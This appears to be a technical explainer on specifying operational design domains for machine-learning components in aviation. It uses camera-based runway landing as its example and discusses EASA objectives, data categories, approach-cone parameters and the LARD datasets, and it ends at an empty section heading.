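# Operational design domains for machine-learning perception in aircraft: specifying them, mapping sensor inputs into them, and covering them

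## What an operational design domain is, and the landing task that serves as the example

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written statement of the conditions under which an automated component is designed to work. For example, the maker of a lane-keeping function for cars might specify motorways with painted lane lines, daylight, dry weather and speeds up to 130 km/h. The maker has to show that the function keeps the car in its lane under those conditions. The maker does not guarantee this on an unmarked country road in snow, where the driver should be steering.

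The idea of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from cars. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering, introduced it in J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. There, an ODD belongs to a driving automation system or one of its features. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) borrowed the wording but changed what it applies to. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) points out that EASA's definition covers only the machine-learning constituent, not the whole system around it. A machine-learning constituent is the group of hardware and software items that contains one or more learned models, together with the processing before and after them. An airliner may therefore have permission to land in fog even though the ODD of its camera-based constituent excludes fog, in which case it has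 to rely on something else to land in those conditions.

A neural network needs a statement of its operating conditions more than ordinary code does, because nobody writes out its rules. It learns them from example images, and the evidence that it works comes from more images of the same kind. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a camera-based landing aid that the Swiss company Daedalean built and studied with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to the paper, the network could do anything if an image comes from outside the operating conditions, and no performance guarantee covers the result.

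Their flight tests in Florida in March 2021 included approaches outside the written limits, which required the sun to be more than 5 degrees above the horizon. On the second flight, the crew kept flying approaches through sunset and beyond. The distance at which the system first locked on to the runway shrank as the light faded, though it never fell below one nautical mile on that series of approaches. On the last landing, in low light, the system did not find the runway at all. The FAA's pilots remarked that they could see a runway in the evening light when the system could not detect it. The system failed by comparison with a pilot's eyes, but it did not fail to meet its specification, because the written limits excluded dusk. The sunset approaches also show that a component may keep working some way beyond the limits within which its designers vouch for it.

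### The geometry of an approach

A vision-based landing system works out where an aircraft is relative to a runway from onboard camera images. To specify the conditions in which it should work, one first has to describe where the aircraft can be during an approach and which way it can be pointing.

The final segment of an instrument approach starts roughly 7 nautical miles (13 km) from the runway, and the aircraft descends along it in a nearly straight line. The near end of the runway has standard painted markings. The threshold is a line across the pavement that shows where the usable runway begins. It is usually followed by a row of stripes that pilots call the piano, then the runway's number. The pilot flies towards the aiming point, which is about 300 metres past the threshold, between two large painted rectangles. The centreline runs down the middle of the runway, and its imaginary extension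 passes beneath the arriving aircraft.

The glide path is the sloping line that the aircraft follows down to the runway, usually at an angle of about 3 degrees. At that angle, the aircraft is about 290 metres above the runway when it is 3 nautical miles away, and 97 metres above it at 1 nautical mile.

Cappi and colleagues describe an aircraft on approach with six numbers, three for its position and three for its attitude (how it points and tilts).

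| Parameter | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Along-track distance | Distance along the extended centreline between the aiming point and the aircraft's nose |
| Lateral path angle | Angle, seen from above, between the centreline and the line from the aiming point to the aircraft |
| Vertical path angle | Angle, seen from the side, between the ground and the line from the aiming point up to the aircraft |
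| Yaw | How far the nose points left or right of the runway's heading |
| Pitch | How far the nose points above or below the horizontal |
| Roll | How far the aircraft banks to one side |

An aircraft's pose is its position and attitude. If a specification sets a minimum and a maximum for each of the six pose parameters, the poses within all six ranges form what Cappi and colleagues call the generic landing approach cone. Theirs extends out to 3 nautical miles. Angles rather than distances define the sides of the cone, so the permitted space narrows as the aircraft comes in, much as a pilot's tolerance for lateral error does. One degree to the left of the centreline is about 65 metres at a distance of 2 nautical miles and less than 10 metres at 0.3 nautical miles.

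The camera's view depends on the aircraft's orientation as well as its position. In a crosswind, a pilot may fly along the centreline with the nose turned a few degrees into the wind, a technique called crabbing. The aircraft then has a lateral path angle of zero with a nonzero yaw. A camera fixed to the airframe turns with the nose, so the runway appears closer to one edge of the image even though the aircraft is correctly positioned.

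The specifications also use different reference points, which is easier to overlook. Balduzzi and colleagues measure distance from the threshold and vertical angle from a point 150 feet (46 metres) past it, while Cappi and colleagues measure both from the aiming point. Suppose an aircraft is one kilometre short of the threshold and exactly on a 3-degree path to the aiming point. It is 1.3 kilometres out at 3.0 degrees by the definitions of Cappi and colleagues, but 1.0 kilometre out at about 3.7 degrees by those of Balduzzi and colleagues. Copying a range from one specification into another without its reference point therefore changes the domain.

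### From a picture to a pose

Airliners can already land automatically, mostly using the Instrument Landing System (ILS), whose ground transmitters send radio beams up the approach path. Installing this equipment everywhere would be expensive, and the aviation magazine AIN (2019) noted that such automatic landing is available at only a limited number of runways. The usual alternative is satellite navigation with correction signals, but Thys, Macabiau and colleagues, in *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, describe how radio interference near airports can degrade or interrupt it, while the network of older ground aids is shrinking to a minimum. A camera uses no radio signals, so jamming does not affect it. Weather does, so Thys and colleagues assume in their risk calculation that the camera will deliver no measurement in one approach out of twenty. Their design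 therefore keeps satellite and inertial navigation as the main source and switches to vision when the satellite service fails.

The common way to get from image to pose has three stages. Cappi and colleagues took theirs from Daedalean's work:

1. A neural network, the detector, searches the full camera image and draws a rectangular box round the runway.
2. Software cuts out the part of the image around the box, and a second neural network finds the runway's four corners in it.
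3. A conventional program computes the pose from the corners.

Only the detector and the corner-finding network are learned. The pose computation is geometry that an engineer can write down and check. It is usually treated as a Perspective-n-Point problem, which means finding the camera pose from the surveyed ground positions of a set of points and the pixels at which those points appear. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a solver that looks for the pose with the smallest mismatch between the pixel positions the network predicts and those the pose would produce. The solver has six unknowns, or three if another instrument supplies the attitude.

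Daedalean's system differs from this outline in the middle stage. Its camera takes six images a second, each of 3000 by 4096 pixels. The system enlarges the detector's box to three times its size and resizes the image inside it to 128 by 128 pixels. From this image, the second network estimates six geometric quantities, including the point where the runway's two long edges would meet if extended and the distance in pixels from that point to the threshold. Balduzzi and colleagues don't rely on corners because trees can hide them and the near ones are out of sight once the aircraft has passed the threshold. A small error in a corner's position can also cause a large error in altitude, because the altitude depends on the angle between the runway's edges. A fixed formula then converts the six quantities into a pose, using the runway's width from a database, and a filter smooths the result over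 successive images.

Newer designs combine the two learned stages into one. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) uses a single network from YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, to find the box and the four corners in one pass. If the network reports several candidate runways, the software keeps the one with the highest confidence score and passes its corners to the Perspective-n-Point solver. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn, 2026) extends the same kind of network to also report the runway's edges as lines, since an edge often remains partly in view after its corners have left the image. Its training images come from real approaches at 95 airports and show an average of 3.4 of the 4 corners and 4.7 of the 5 lines. The paper evaluates the lines only in the image and does not test whether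 they make the estimate of the aircraft's pose more accurate.

All these pipelines output far fewer numbers than they take in. Fritsch and colleagues feed their network images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each image holds 3,145,728 numbers, while the output pose holds six. A pilot and an engineer can agree on limits for distance, path angle or roll, but they have no comparable way to agree on limits for three million colour values, so the ODD of a landing system starts from the pose and the conditions around it.

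### Where vision-based landing stands in 2026

The technology has flown, but Airbus, one of the companies that has worked on it longest, describes its Vision Landing Application as "still in the research phase and far from commercial certification" (*Computer vision automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits*, 2026). The application analyses runway features from onboard cameras in real time. Airbus wants it to provide an additional, independent source of position, which might one day allow automatic landing at airports without advanced ground equipment. In June 2026, at the VivaTech technology fair in Paris, Airbus invited visitors to try an "AI-assisted landing demonstration" at an interactive booth (Airbus, 2026). The exhibit was meant to explain the idea, and no aircraft landed as part of it.

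About eight years of projects led to the exhibit. Airbus began its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project (ATTOL) in June 2018 to test whether an aircraft could navigate an airport by image recognition, without ground equipment such as ILS. DragonFly followed in November 2020 and dealt with harder conditions, such as bad weather and unequipped airfields. Optimate, which started in 2023, put an A350 cockpit on a ground vehicle, and in June 2026 Airbus still planned to finish the project with a fully automated gate-to-gate mission on an A350 test aircraft. *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (Comoglio, 2026) reported in October that the three-year demonstrator had ended after 500 hours on the tarmac. Those hours may have matured the cameras and the software, but they are not evidence about landing because they were spent on ground operations.

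Matthieu Gallas, who leads work on autonomy at Airbus, gave much the same assessment in an interview with Wormald for *Airbus's edge-AI vision could help pilots land jets without ground assistance*. When asked whether public opinion would hold the technology back, he pointed instead to certification and the long work of gathering evidence of performance.

Other groups have flown such systems on smaller aircraft. AIN reported in 2019 on tests of vision-assisted automatic landing with a DA42, a light twin-engined aeroplane. Thys and colleagues count the flight experiments of C2Land, a German project that combines camera, inertial and ordinary satellite data, among the most advanced demonstrations so far. In Daedalean's Florida campaign, a human pilot flew a Cessna 182 on two flights with eighteen approaches while a display showed the system's guidance. The system performed well on most approaches,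 including several at an airport absent from its training data. On two approaches to that airport, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system never settled on the right one. It withheld guidance because its uncertainty was too high. Between airports, it briefly mistook a river with two bridges for a runway. A component meant to reject unfamiliar images was unfinished and switched off during the tests, so they provide little evidence of how the complete design would have handled the river.

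Cameras are already common on commercial aircraft, where they help crews see during approach and taxiing. Thys and colleagues observe that they rarely receive "operational credit", so a crew may seldom rely on the camera to fly an approach it could not otherwise fly. A certified landing system would need that credit, and its makers would have to state exactly where it applies. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on open runway image datasets, accepts that landing by vision alone is technically feasible but finds that published systems mostly rely on proprietary data or a single simulator, and that their developers rarely disclose the ODD in detail. Balduzzi and colleagues and Cappi and colleagues did publish their ODDs, parameter by parameter.

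## How the domain is passed down from the aircraft to the learned model

Aircraft engineers derive the ODD of a machine-learning constituent from the conditions in which the whole aircraft has to operate, giving each layer of the design its share of those conditions. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works when the lowest layer is a learned model. Its four authors came from Thales, Rockdale Systems, NASA's Ames Research Center and Airbus, and they meant their vocabulary for an industry standard then in preparation.

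Aviation engineers already divide an aircraft's requirements among its systems, then among subsystems, and finally among individual hardware and software items. Kaakai and colleagues divide the operating conditions in the same way. They call the conditions for the end product its operational domain (OD), and the share assigned to a lower layer is that layer's ODD. With machine learning, the team must then turn the conditions into a collection of data.

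### From the mission to the model

The makers of a camera-based aid that shows the crew where the aircraft is during a landing first write a concept of operations. This document describes who will use the system, for which tasks and in what situations. EASA explains what it expects of the document in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (2024). The document should include scenarios in which the system performs badly. One scenario might be a routine approach in daylight, and another might have the crew break off the landing after the camera loses sight of the runway in cloud.

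The concept of operations also has to define the OD, which restates the scenarios' conditions as parameters with ranges. Some of these ranges depend on each other. For example, an aircraft may tolerate less crosswind on a wet runway than on a dry one, so a single crosswind limit would be too strict for dry runways or too lax for wet ones.

Engineers then break the system's functions into smaller ones until they can assign each to a particular item. This step separates the learned part of the system from the rest. In the landing pipeline, the neural networks go into the machine-learning constituent, which gets its own ODD.

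EASA asks for this additional domain because system-level conditions are too coarse to guide the choice of training data. An OD might permit haze, but the team collecting images needs to know how much contrast the runway may lose. The constituent's ODD therefore refines the relevant parameters of the OD and adds others that matter only at the sensor, such as brightness, contrast and camera blur from vibration. EASA wants developers to trace each parameter to its counterpart in the OD where one exists.

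The last step passes the domain from the constituent to the model. A constituent can contain several models, and Kaakai and colleagues give each its own ODD. In the landing pipeline, the detector searches the full image, but the corner-finding network receives only the part around the detector's box. A runway near the edge of the frame may therefore be difficult for the detector but ordinary for the corner-finding network.

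### Why a lower domain may be smaller or larger

The simplest allocation gives a lower layer the same domain as the layer above. The lower domain is often smaller because the developers lack data for some conditions or the model does not perform well enough in them. EASA accepts, for example, that the constituent may have tighter weather limits than the system around it. Something else must then cover the conditions left out, as with the airliner that lands in fog.

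A lower-level domain can also be larger than the one above it. Kaakai and colleagues mention this as a way to make a model more robust, and EASA allows it in exceptional cases, for one or a few parameters. For example, the model in a landing aid that has to work from 3 nautical miles might be trained on images from as far as 3.5, so that 3 is not at the edge of its training data. The extra training range does not authorize use of the aid beyond 3 nautical miles.

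Shrinking the domain is the riskier of the two. EASA expects developers to revise the ODD repeatedly and suggests they could stop once the model meets its performance requirements. A team could then meet them either by improving the model or by excluding the conditions in which it fails. EASA's safeguard is that requirements that arise during development have to go back to the system's engineers and into the safety assessment. If a team removes dusk from the ODD, the people responsible for the whole aircraft should find out and decide what will guide it at dusk.

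### Environmental, operational and system health parameters

Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters of an OD or ODD into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as temperature, wind, rain, ice and dust. Operational parameters describe the aircraft's own state, including its altitude, speed, pitch, roll and yaw. System health parameters define which faults the component must tolerate. A specification might require the component to work only when there are no faults, or also with an ageing sensor or a damaged control surface.

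For a landing aid, the aircraft's pose is mostly an operational parameter and the sun's height is an environmental one. A dirty camera lens would belong to system health, which is easy to forget because training images normally come from cameras in good condition. The groups are more a checklist than a strict classification. For instance, Kaakai and colleagues list blur as an environmental parameter, although EASA's example of blur comes from camera vibration.

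Each parameter needs a range of permitted values and, where it matters, a distribution of how often those values occur. Together, the ranges define a region with one dimension per parameter. The domain is usually only part of that region, because some combinations of permitted values never occur.

### A take-off domain with two parameters

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate the allocation with a flight envelope, the set of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft may fly. They give speed as a Mach number, the ratio of true airspeed to the local speed of sound. In their example, the OD is the envelope for all phases of flight. The machine-learning constituent is used only during take-off, so its ODD is the low, slow part of the envelope, from Mach 0 to 0.4 (about 490 km/h at sea level) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it.

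Some airfields lie below sea level, but in the example the developers have too little take-off data from them to train a model. They therefore set the lower limit of the model's ODD at 0 feet and leave the constituent's ODD unchanged. Between −1,300 and 0 feet, the constituent must still perform its function, but without the model.

Kaakai and colleagues draw both domains with five sides rather than as full rectangles, because there are no runways at 15,000 feet and so no aircraft is stationary at that altitude. They then sort the data a component might receive by where it falls relative to the domain. The examples in this table refer to the model's ODD.

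| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that belongs to the ODD | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that does not belong to the ODD | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft |
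| Outlier | Data outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Wrong data that an error has placed inside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 2,000 ft, after a scaling error removed a zero from 20,000 |
| Novelty | Data that satisfy every written parameter but would have been excluded had a missing parameter been specified | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in warmer air than the training data came from |

In computer vision, an "inlier" is usually a good data point, but here it is a corrupted one. Kaakai and colleagues' formal definition of a corner case requires only one parameter at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case too. But their worked examples all have two parameters at their limits, and the table follows the examples.

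A point's category depends on the domain. The next table shows how the categories of five points change between the model's ODD, the constituent's ODD as specified, and a corrected constituent ODD that extends to Mach 0.5. Kaakai and colleagues classify most of these points, and the other classifications follow from their definitions.

| Point | Model's ODD | Constituent's ODD as specified | Constituent's ODD up to Mach 0.5 |
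|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.1, 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal | Nominal |
| Mach 0.4, 0 ft | Feasible corner case | Edge case | Nominal |
| Mach 0.4, −1,300 ft | Outlier | Feasible corner case | Edge case |
| Mach 0.45, 5,000 ft | Outlier | Outlier | Nominal |
| Mach 0.5, −1,300 ft | Outlier | Outlier | Feasible corner case |

This helps decide which layer has to deal with unsuitable data. At Mach 0.4 and −1,300 feet, the constituent has to accept the data but keep them away from its model, for example by filtering them before the model runs. At Mach 0.45, the data are outside the constituent's ODD too, so the surrounding subsystem has to recognise this and switch to another function. If both layers relied on the same filter, one of these two cases would be unprotected.

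### How operation reveals a wrong domain

The corrected limit of Mach 0.5 comes from heavy cargo aircraft, which often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Kaakai and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch. The designers may never have intended the component for cargo aircraft, in which case its use has to be restricted accordingly. Or they may have overlooked a requirement and discovered it only when cargo aircraft started flying with the component, in which case the actual operating domain extends to Mach 0.5 even though the specified limit is lower.

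The model has learned from data up to Mach 0.4, so if developers rewrite the limit, they also have to collect data for the higher speeds and test the model on them, or keep blocking those speeds. Kaakai and colleagues ask developers to analyse outliers from service because some are faults, while others are normal flights that the specification wrongly left out.

The error is visible with the cargo aircraft because Mach 0.45 exceeds a written limit. Novelty is harder to deal with because the inputs stay within the limits. In the take-off example, the specification ignores air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft at the same true airspeed has a lower Mach number on a warm day. Kaakai and colleagues describe a case in which the model should respond as it would at Mach 0.3 but responds as it would at Mach 0.225, because that is what the input looks like. Both values are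 well inside the domain, so checking the limits would not detect the error.

These numbers exaggerate the effect. At 14,000 feet in a standard atmosphere, the air would have to warm from about −13°C to 190°C to lower Mach 0.3 to 0.225 at the same true airspeed. A day 20°C warmer than usual would lower it only to about 0.29. The example shows how a missing temperature could cause an error, but not how large that error would be in practice.

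Kaakai and colleagues conclude that a monitor may be unable to detect novelty during operation, because developers who knew how to detect it would already have included the relevant parameter in the ODD. A monitor can sometimes catch the effect of novelty, when the model's output falls outside a plausible range. Otherwise, the main defence is to search thoroughly for missing parameters before the model goes into service. Inliers are also difficult to notice, but a second, dissimilar source of the same quantity can expose them. If another instrument reads 20,000 feet, the scaling error in the example becomes obvious.

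### What EASA asks developers to show

EASA's Concept Paper is guidance for applicants and is not yet binding. It covers models that finish learning before approval, and sets out numbered objectives with suggestions for meeting them. The objectives on the ODD apply throughout development. Objective DA-03 requires developers to define the parameters, and its suggestions use the same categories as Kaakai and colleagues, from nominal data to novelties. DA-07 requires experts on the system and on the constituent to review whether the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies are correct and complete. DM-01 then ties data collection to the resulting domain.

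Two later objectives require developers to check whether this work was adequate. Objective DM-08 covers the ODD and the data used to train and test the model. Developers have to confirm that both were appropriate, which includes reassessing the ODD, checking that they identified the input space correctly, and showing that the test data cover the whole ODD. They can finish this step only after verifying the model on the hardware that will run it in the aircraft. By then, they know more about the model than when they wrote the ODD, and they may notice a parameter that they missed.

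Under Objective LM-16, developers confirm that they have completed verification of the trained model. EASA's supporting activities include evaluating the model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". Stability tests, which check how much small disturbances of the input change the output, should also cover the whole ODD. Objective IMP-12 applies the same requirement for pairwise coverage to the constituent.

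The six pose parameters of a landing system form 15 pairs. Covering every pair takes far fewer tests than covering every combination. It can reveal that a model fails at a large roll angle and a long distance, but it can miss a failure that also requires a third condition, such as a low sun. EASA leaves open how finely a developer should divide each range, and under DM-08 it asks only for the "necessary level" of completeness. Two developers could therefore claim the same coverage after very different amounts of testing, unless EASA agrees on the details with each.

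EASA also considers the reuse of models. A developer who wants to use a trained model in a new product has to compare the old ODD with the new one. A landing function approved for one airport may need a new approval for another, even if its model has performed well at the first.

### Standards and rules in late 2026

The standard that Kaakai and colleagues wrote for is still unfinished, according to the latest public accounts. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it. It is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. The committee opened the draft for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Slides from that month in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) show that the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual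 Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists target dates as late as June 2027 for companion documents, including one with supporting information for the standard.

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, it published draft rules for public comment in a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and EASA presents it as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This first notice is generic, but Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that EASA would issue a second in 2026 to bring the framework into the regulations for individual aviation domains.

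When EASA (2026) presented its approach to civil aviation directors from Asia and the Pacific in Kuala Lumpur in September 2026, it still referred to the draft rules as NPA 2025-07 and to the next edition of its Concept Paper as "Proposed Issue 03". MLEAP, a project under the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, has studied questions that Issue 2 leaves open, including whether data sets are representative and how far performance carries over to new data. EASA expects the findings to support its rulemaking.

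The joint committee also presented the draft standard at the FAA's technical exchange meeting on machine learning in August 2025. This suggests that the United States and Europe may end up with a shared process, though the presentation does not commit the FAA to one. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reports on broader American research, carried out from September 2021 to September 2024, that evaluated existing verification methods. It describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

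### A procedure for writing the two domains

In its objectives, EASA specifies what developers have to produce, but not a format or method for defining an OD or ODD. To fill this gap, Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) wrote a five-step procedure, published in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). The steps cover, in order, the concept of operations, the OD, the breakdown of functions, the constituent's ODD, and the model's architecture and inputs.

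Werner and colleagues write both domains as tables, in a format adapted from a standard for automated driving. Each row names one attribute, gives its values and unit, and states whether the domain includes or excludes them. Nobody may operate the system in an excluded condition. Anything missing from the table is assumed to be harmless, and developers have to check that assumption afterwards. This convention keeps the table short, but it could also let a missing temperature go unnoticed. For the ODD, they add two columns that give each parameter's distribution and the sensor or other source that supplies the parameter.

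One method of deriving the ODD from the OD first identifies which of the OD's attributes affect the constituent's function. It then translates these into quantities that the constituent can perceive and adds the properties of the sensors. Finally, it uses existing data sets, industry standards and a diagram of the objects involved and their relations to find anything still missing from the ODD.

The test case is PYCASX, a research system that warns pilots of an imminent mid-air collision. It draws on ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that rely on large precomputed tables of advice. These tables are hard to fit on certified aircraft hardware, so PYCASX uses neural networks to compress them. One constituent advises pilots to climb or descend and another advises them to turn, and each has its own ODD.

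Altitude is an example of a parameter that changes as the domain is passed down. The OD allows both aircraft to fly anywhere between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, but the constituent for vertical advice uses only the difference between their altitudes. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, so this difference can shrink by up to 10,000 feet per minute. The constituent's look-ahead time is at most 60 seconds. Two aircraft more than 10,000 feet apart in altitude cannot meet within that time, so the constituent's ODD limits the difference to 10,000 feet in either direction.

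The same arithmetic explains the range in the constituent for horizontal advice. If two aircraft approach head-on at 600 knots each, the distance between them shrinks by 20 nautical miles, or about 121,500 feet, in a minute, and the ODD allows distances up to 122,000 feet. Neither limit appears in the OD, but an engineer can trace both back to it and would know to revise them if the permitted speeds changed.

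Other entries are less convincing. Werner and colleagues set the pilot's reaction time to zero, in line with earlier research on these systems, and assume that satellite positions contain no error. Taken literally, this domain excludes every flight with a human pilot. The values are acceptable for demonstrating the procedure, but a developer seeking approval would have to replace them with realistic ranges and probably retrain the networks.

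Werner and colleagues compare their result with an ODD that the MLEAP project wrote for a similar system. MLEAP's ODD has six ranges, while their ODD for horizontal advice has 16 attributes. MLEAP's does not specify the type of aircraft, for example, so it would allow data from helicopters. Werner and colleagues also criticise it for omitting the distributions that EASA requires, but their own tables give distributions only for constant parameters and leave the others blank until the developers have collected the data.

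Developers need the distribution to judge whether their data resemble real operations. If they derive it from the data, the two will match even when the data are a poor sample of real flights. Werner and colleagues report that EASA's guidance leaves unclear whether developers may base an ODD on collected data. They chose to work down from the requirements instead, but did not do so for the distributions.

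Werner and colleagues drew eleven requirements from EASA's objectives and judged that the test case met eight in full and three in part. This suggests that a team can follow the procedure, though nobody has yet shown that a different team would arrive at the same ODD. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that sorting the attributes depends on the developers' judgement.

The tables also cannot make one range depend on another or describe how conditions change over time, although EASA explicitly wants dependent ranges where they are appropriate. They could not express the take-off domain with its missing corner, and would admit a stationary aircraft at 15,000 feet. The approach cone is easier to express because its sides are angles, and each angle can have one fixed range.

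## Specifying the landing domain by distance, path angle and attitude

Cappi and colleagues' approach cone gives each of the six pose parameters one fixed range, based on aeronautical standards. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres) from the aiming point. Its vertical path angle must be between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, and its lateral path angle within 4 degrees of the centreline. Yaw and roll may each reach 10 degrees in either direction. Pitch may range from 8 degrees nose-down to level.

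At 3 nautical miles, these limits put the aircraft between 213 and 369 metres above the runway and at most 389 metres to either side of the centreline. At the near end, 150 metres short of the aiming point, it is 6 to 10 metres up and at most 10 metres to the side. The aiming point is 300 metres past the threshold, so by then the aircraft has already crossed the threshold and its piano-key markings.

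The pitch range is odd, because airliners usually fly the final approach with the nose slightly above the horizon. Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues, in *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection*, varied the pitch of a simulated Airbus A320 from 0 to 10 degrees nose-up, so the two ranges overlap only at zero. The camera probably explains the difference. Cappi and colleagues assume that it directly faces the runway, so their pitch may describe the direction of the camera rather than the airframe. If a camera points 5 degrees below the nose and the aircraft pitches up by 3 degrees, the camera points 2 degrees below the horizon. A specification should therefore state the camera's mounting angle along with the pitch range.

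### Four restrictions on the cone

Cappi and colleagues first required the system to support a landing from anywhere in the cone. They then added four conditions, which they say the system's engineers have to negotiate and accept.

The runway must have piano markings, which Cappi and colleagues count among the features people use to recognise a runway. This requirement excludes smaller runways with other markings.

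The aircraft must also be in the approach cone of only one runway, because an object detector can find runways but can hardly select the correct one for landing without further help. Other runways may be visible as long as the aircraft is outside their cones. If two parallel runways are 300 metres apart and their aiming points are level, an aircraft more than 4.3 kilometres away and exactly on the centreline of one is also within 4 degrees of the centreline of the other. The outermost 1.3 kilometres of a perfect approach would then be outside the domain.

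The whole runway has to be visible because LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), the open dataset to which Cappi and colleagues apply their ODD, labels each runway by the pixel positions of its four corners. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025) excludes cases with hidden corners from the task. But the visibility condition cannot be met at the near end of the cone, where the threshold and its two corners are behind the aircraft. The usable domain must therefore end some way before the aircraft reaches 0.08 nautical miles.

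The last condition is clear daylight without clouds or precipitation. LARD's synthetic images come from Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite imagery but could not simulate bad weather or a realistic night. Cappi and colleagues did not consider these limits critical, so they wrote them into the system's ODD. A fair-weather landing aid could still be useful, since most accidents of non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing in good weather, as Ducoffe and colleagues point out. However, the condition does not show how the network performs in cloud or at dusk, because it follows from the choice of image software and not from a test of the network.

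Cappi and colleagues later connected their generator to Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can render weather, and called the restriction obsolete. *LARD 2.0* keeps it because some of the new dataset's five image sources still cannot render night or bad weather, and the restriction makes the sources easier to compare. *LARD 2.0* drops the single-runway condition, on the grounds that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

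### The revised cone in LARD 2.0

*LARD 2.0* also changes the cone itself. The table sets the two versions side by side.

| Parameter | Cappi and colleagues | *LARD 2.0* |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | 0.08 to 3 NM (148 to 5,556 m) before the aiming point | 280 to 6,000 m before the threshold |
| Lateral path angle | Within 4°, from the aiming point | Within 3°, from the threshold |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8°, from the aiming point, 300 m past the threshold | 1.8° to 5.2°, from a point 305 m past the threshold |
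| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
| Yaw | Within 10° | Within 24° from 6,000 to 2,500 m, then within 18.5° |
| Roll | Within 10° | Within 30° from 6,000 to 4,500 m, within 15° to 2,500 m, then within 10° |

The reference point for distance and lateral angle moved from the aiming point to the threshold, while the reference point for vertical angle moved by only 5 metres. The old cone runs from 5,256 metres before the threshold to 152 metres past it. The new cone starts about 740 metres further out and stops 280 metres before the threshold, so it excludes the stretch where the near corners are behind the aircraft.

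The revision tightened only the near end and the lateral angle, although *LARD 2.0* describes it as a tightening of the cone. The lateral limit is much stricter close to the threshold because the angle is smaller and starts from a point nearer to the aircraft. At 280 metres before the threshold, the old cone allows 41 metres either side of the centreline and the new one allows 15 metres.

The ranges of the other angles widened or stayed the same. At 3,000 metres before the threshold, the vertical limits are now 197 metres apart, up from 92. The pitch range grew from 8 to 20 degrees and now includes nose-up attitudes. Multiplying the widths of all five angular ranges gives a rough measure of how many orientations and directions each cone admits at a given distance. By this measure, the new cone is about 7 times as large as the old one in the segment nearest the runway and 29 times as large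 in the farthest. A developer who adopts the new cone has much more to cover with the same number of images.

The stepped limits on yaw and roll make sense because an aircraft may still be turning onto the centreline several kilometres out but should be nearly wings-level shortly before landing. They are also an example of the dependent ranges that EASA asks for. The steps are crude, though, because an aircraft holding a steady 20-degree bank leaves the domain when its distance drops from 4,501 to 4,499 metres.

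### Poses that cross the boundary

A pose is inside the cone if each parameter is within its range, so checking this should be simple. *LARD 2.0* describes two reasons why images meant to be inside the cone can end up outside it.

The first concerns how rotations combine. The dataset's generator measures pitch and roll relative to the aircraft's body but yaw relative to the runway's heading. It applies the rotations one after another, so each can alter the effect of the others. Suppose it turns the aircraft 20 degrees away from the runway's heading, banks it by 30 degrees and then lowers the nose by 15 degrees. All three values are permitted in the farthest segment. But the wings are tilted when the nose goes down, so the nose also swings sideways, by arctan(tan(pitch) × sin(roll)), or 7.6 degrees here. Depending on the direction of the bank, the actual yaw is 12.4 or 27.6 degrees, and 27.6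 is over the limit of 24. Under the older, narrower limits on pitch and roll, the swing could not exceed 1.4 degrees.

The other reason is that the same coordinates do not mark the same place in every image source. Satellite pictures may be slightly misaligned with the ground, elevation models differ, and flight simulators simplify the terrain, so a runway's position can differ by a few metres between sources. *LARD 2.0* corrected for this by taking an image of each threshold from directly above in each source, using a trained detector to find the runway's corners, and calculating their coordinates. Each source then had its own list of coordinates, so the labels fit the images.

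The aircraft's position relative to the runway still differs between sources, and this matters most close to the runway. An aircraft 280 metres before the threshold at a lateral angle of 2.8 degrees is inside the cone. If another source places the runway 3 metres further away to the side, the angle becomes 3.4 degrees and the aircraft is outside. At 6,000 metres, the same shift changes the angle by only 0.03 degrees.

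### A margin around the domain

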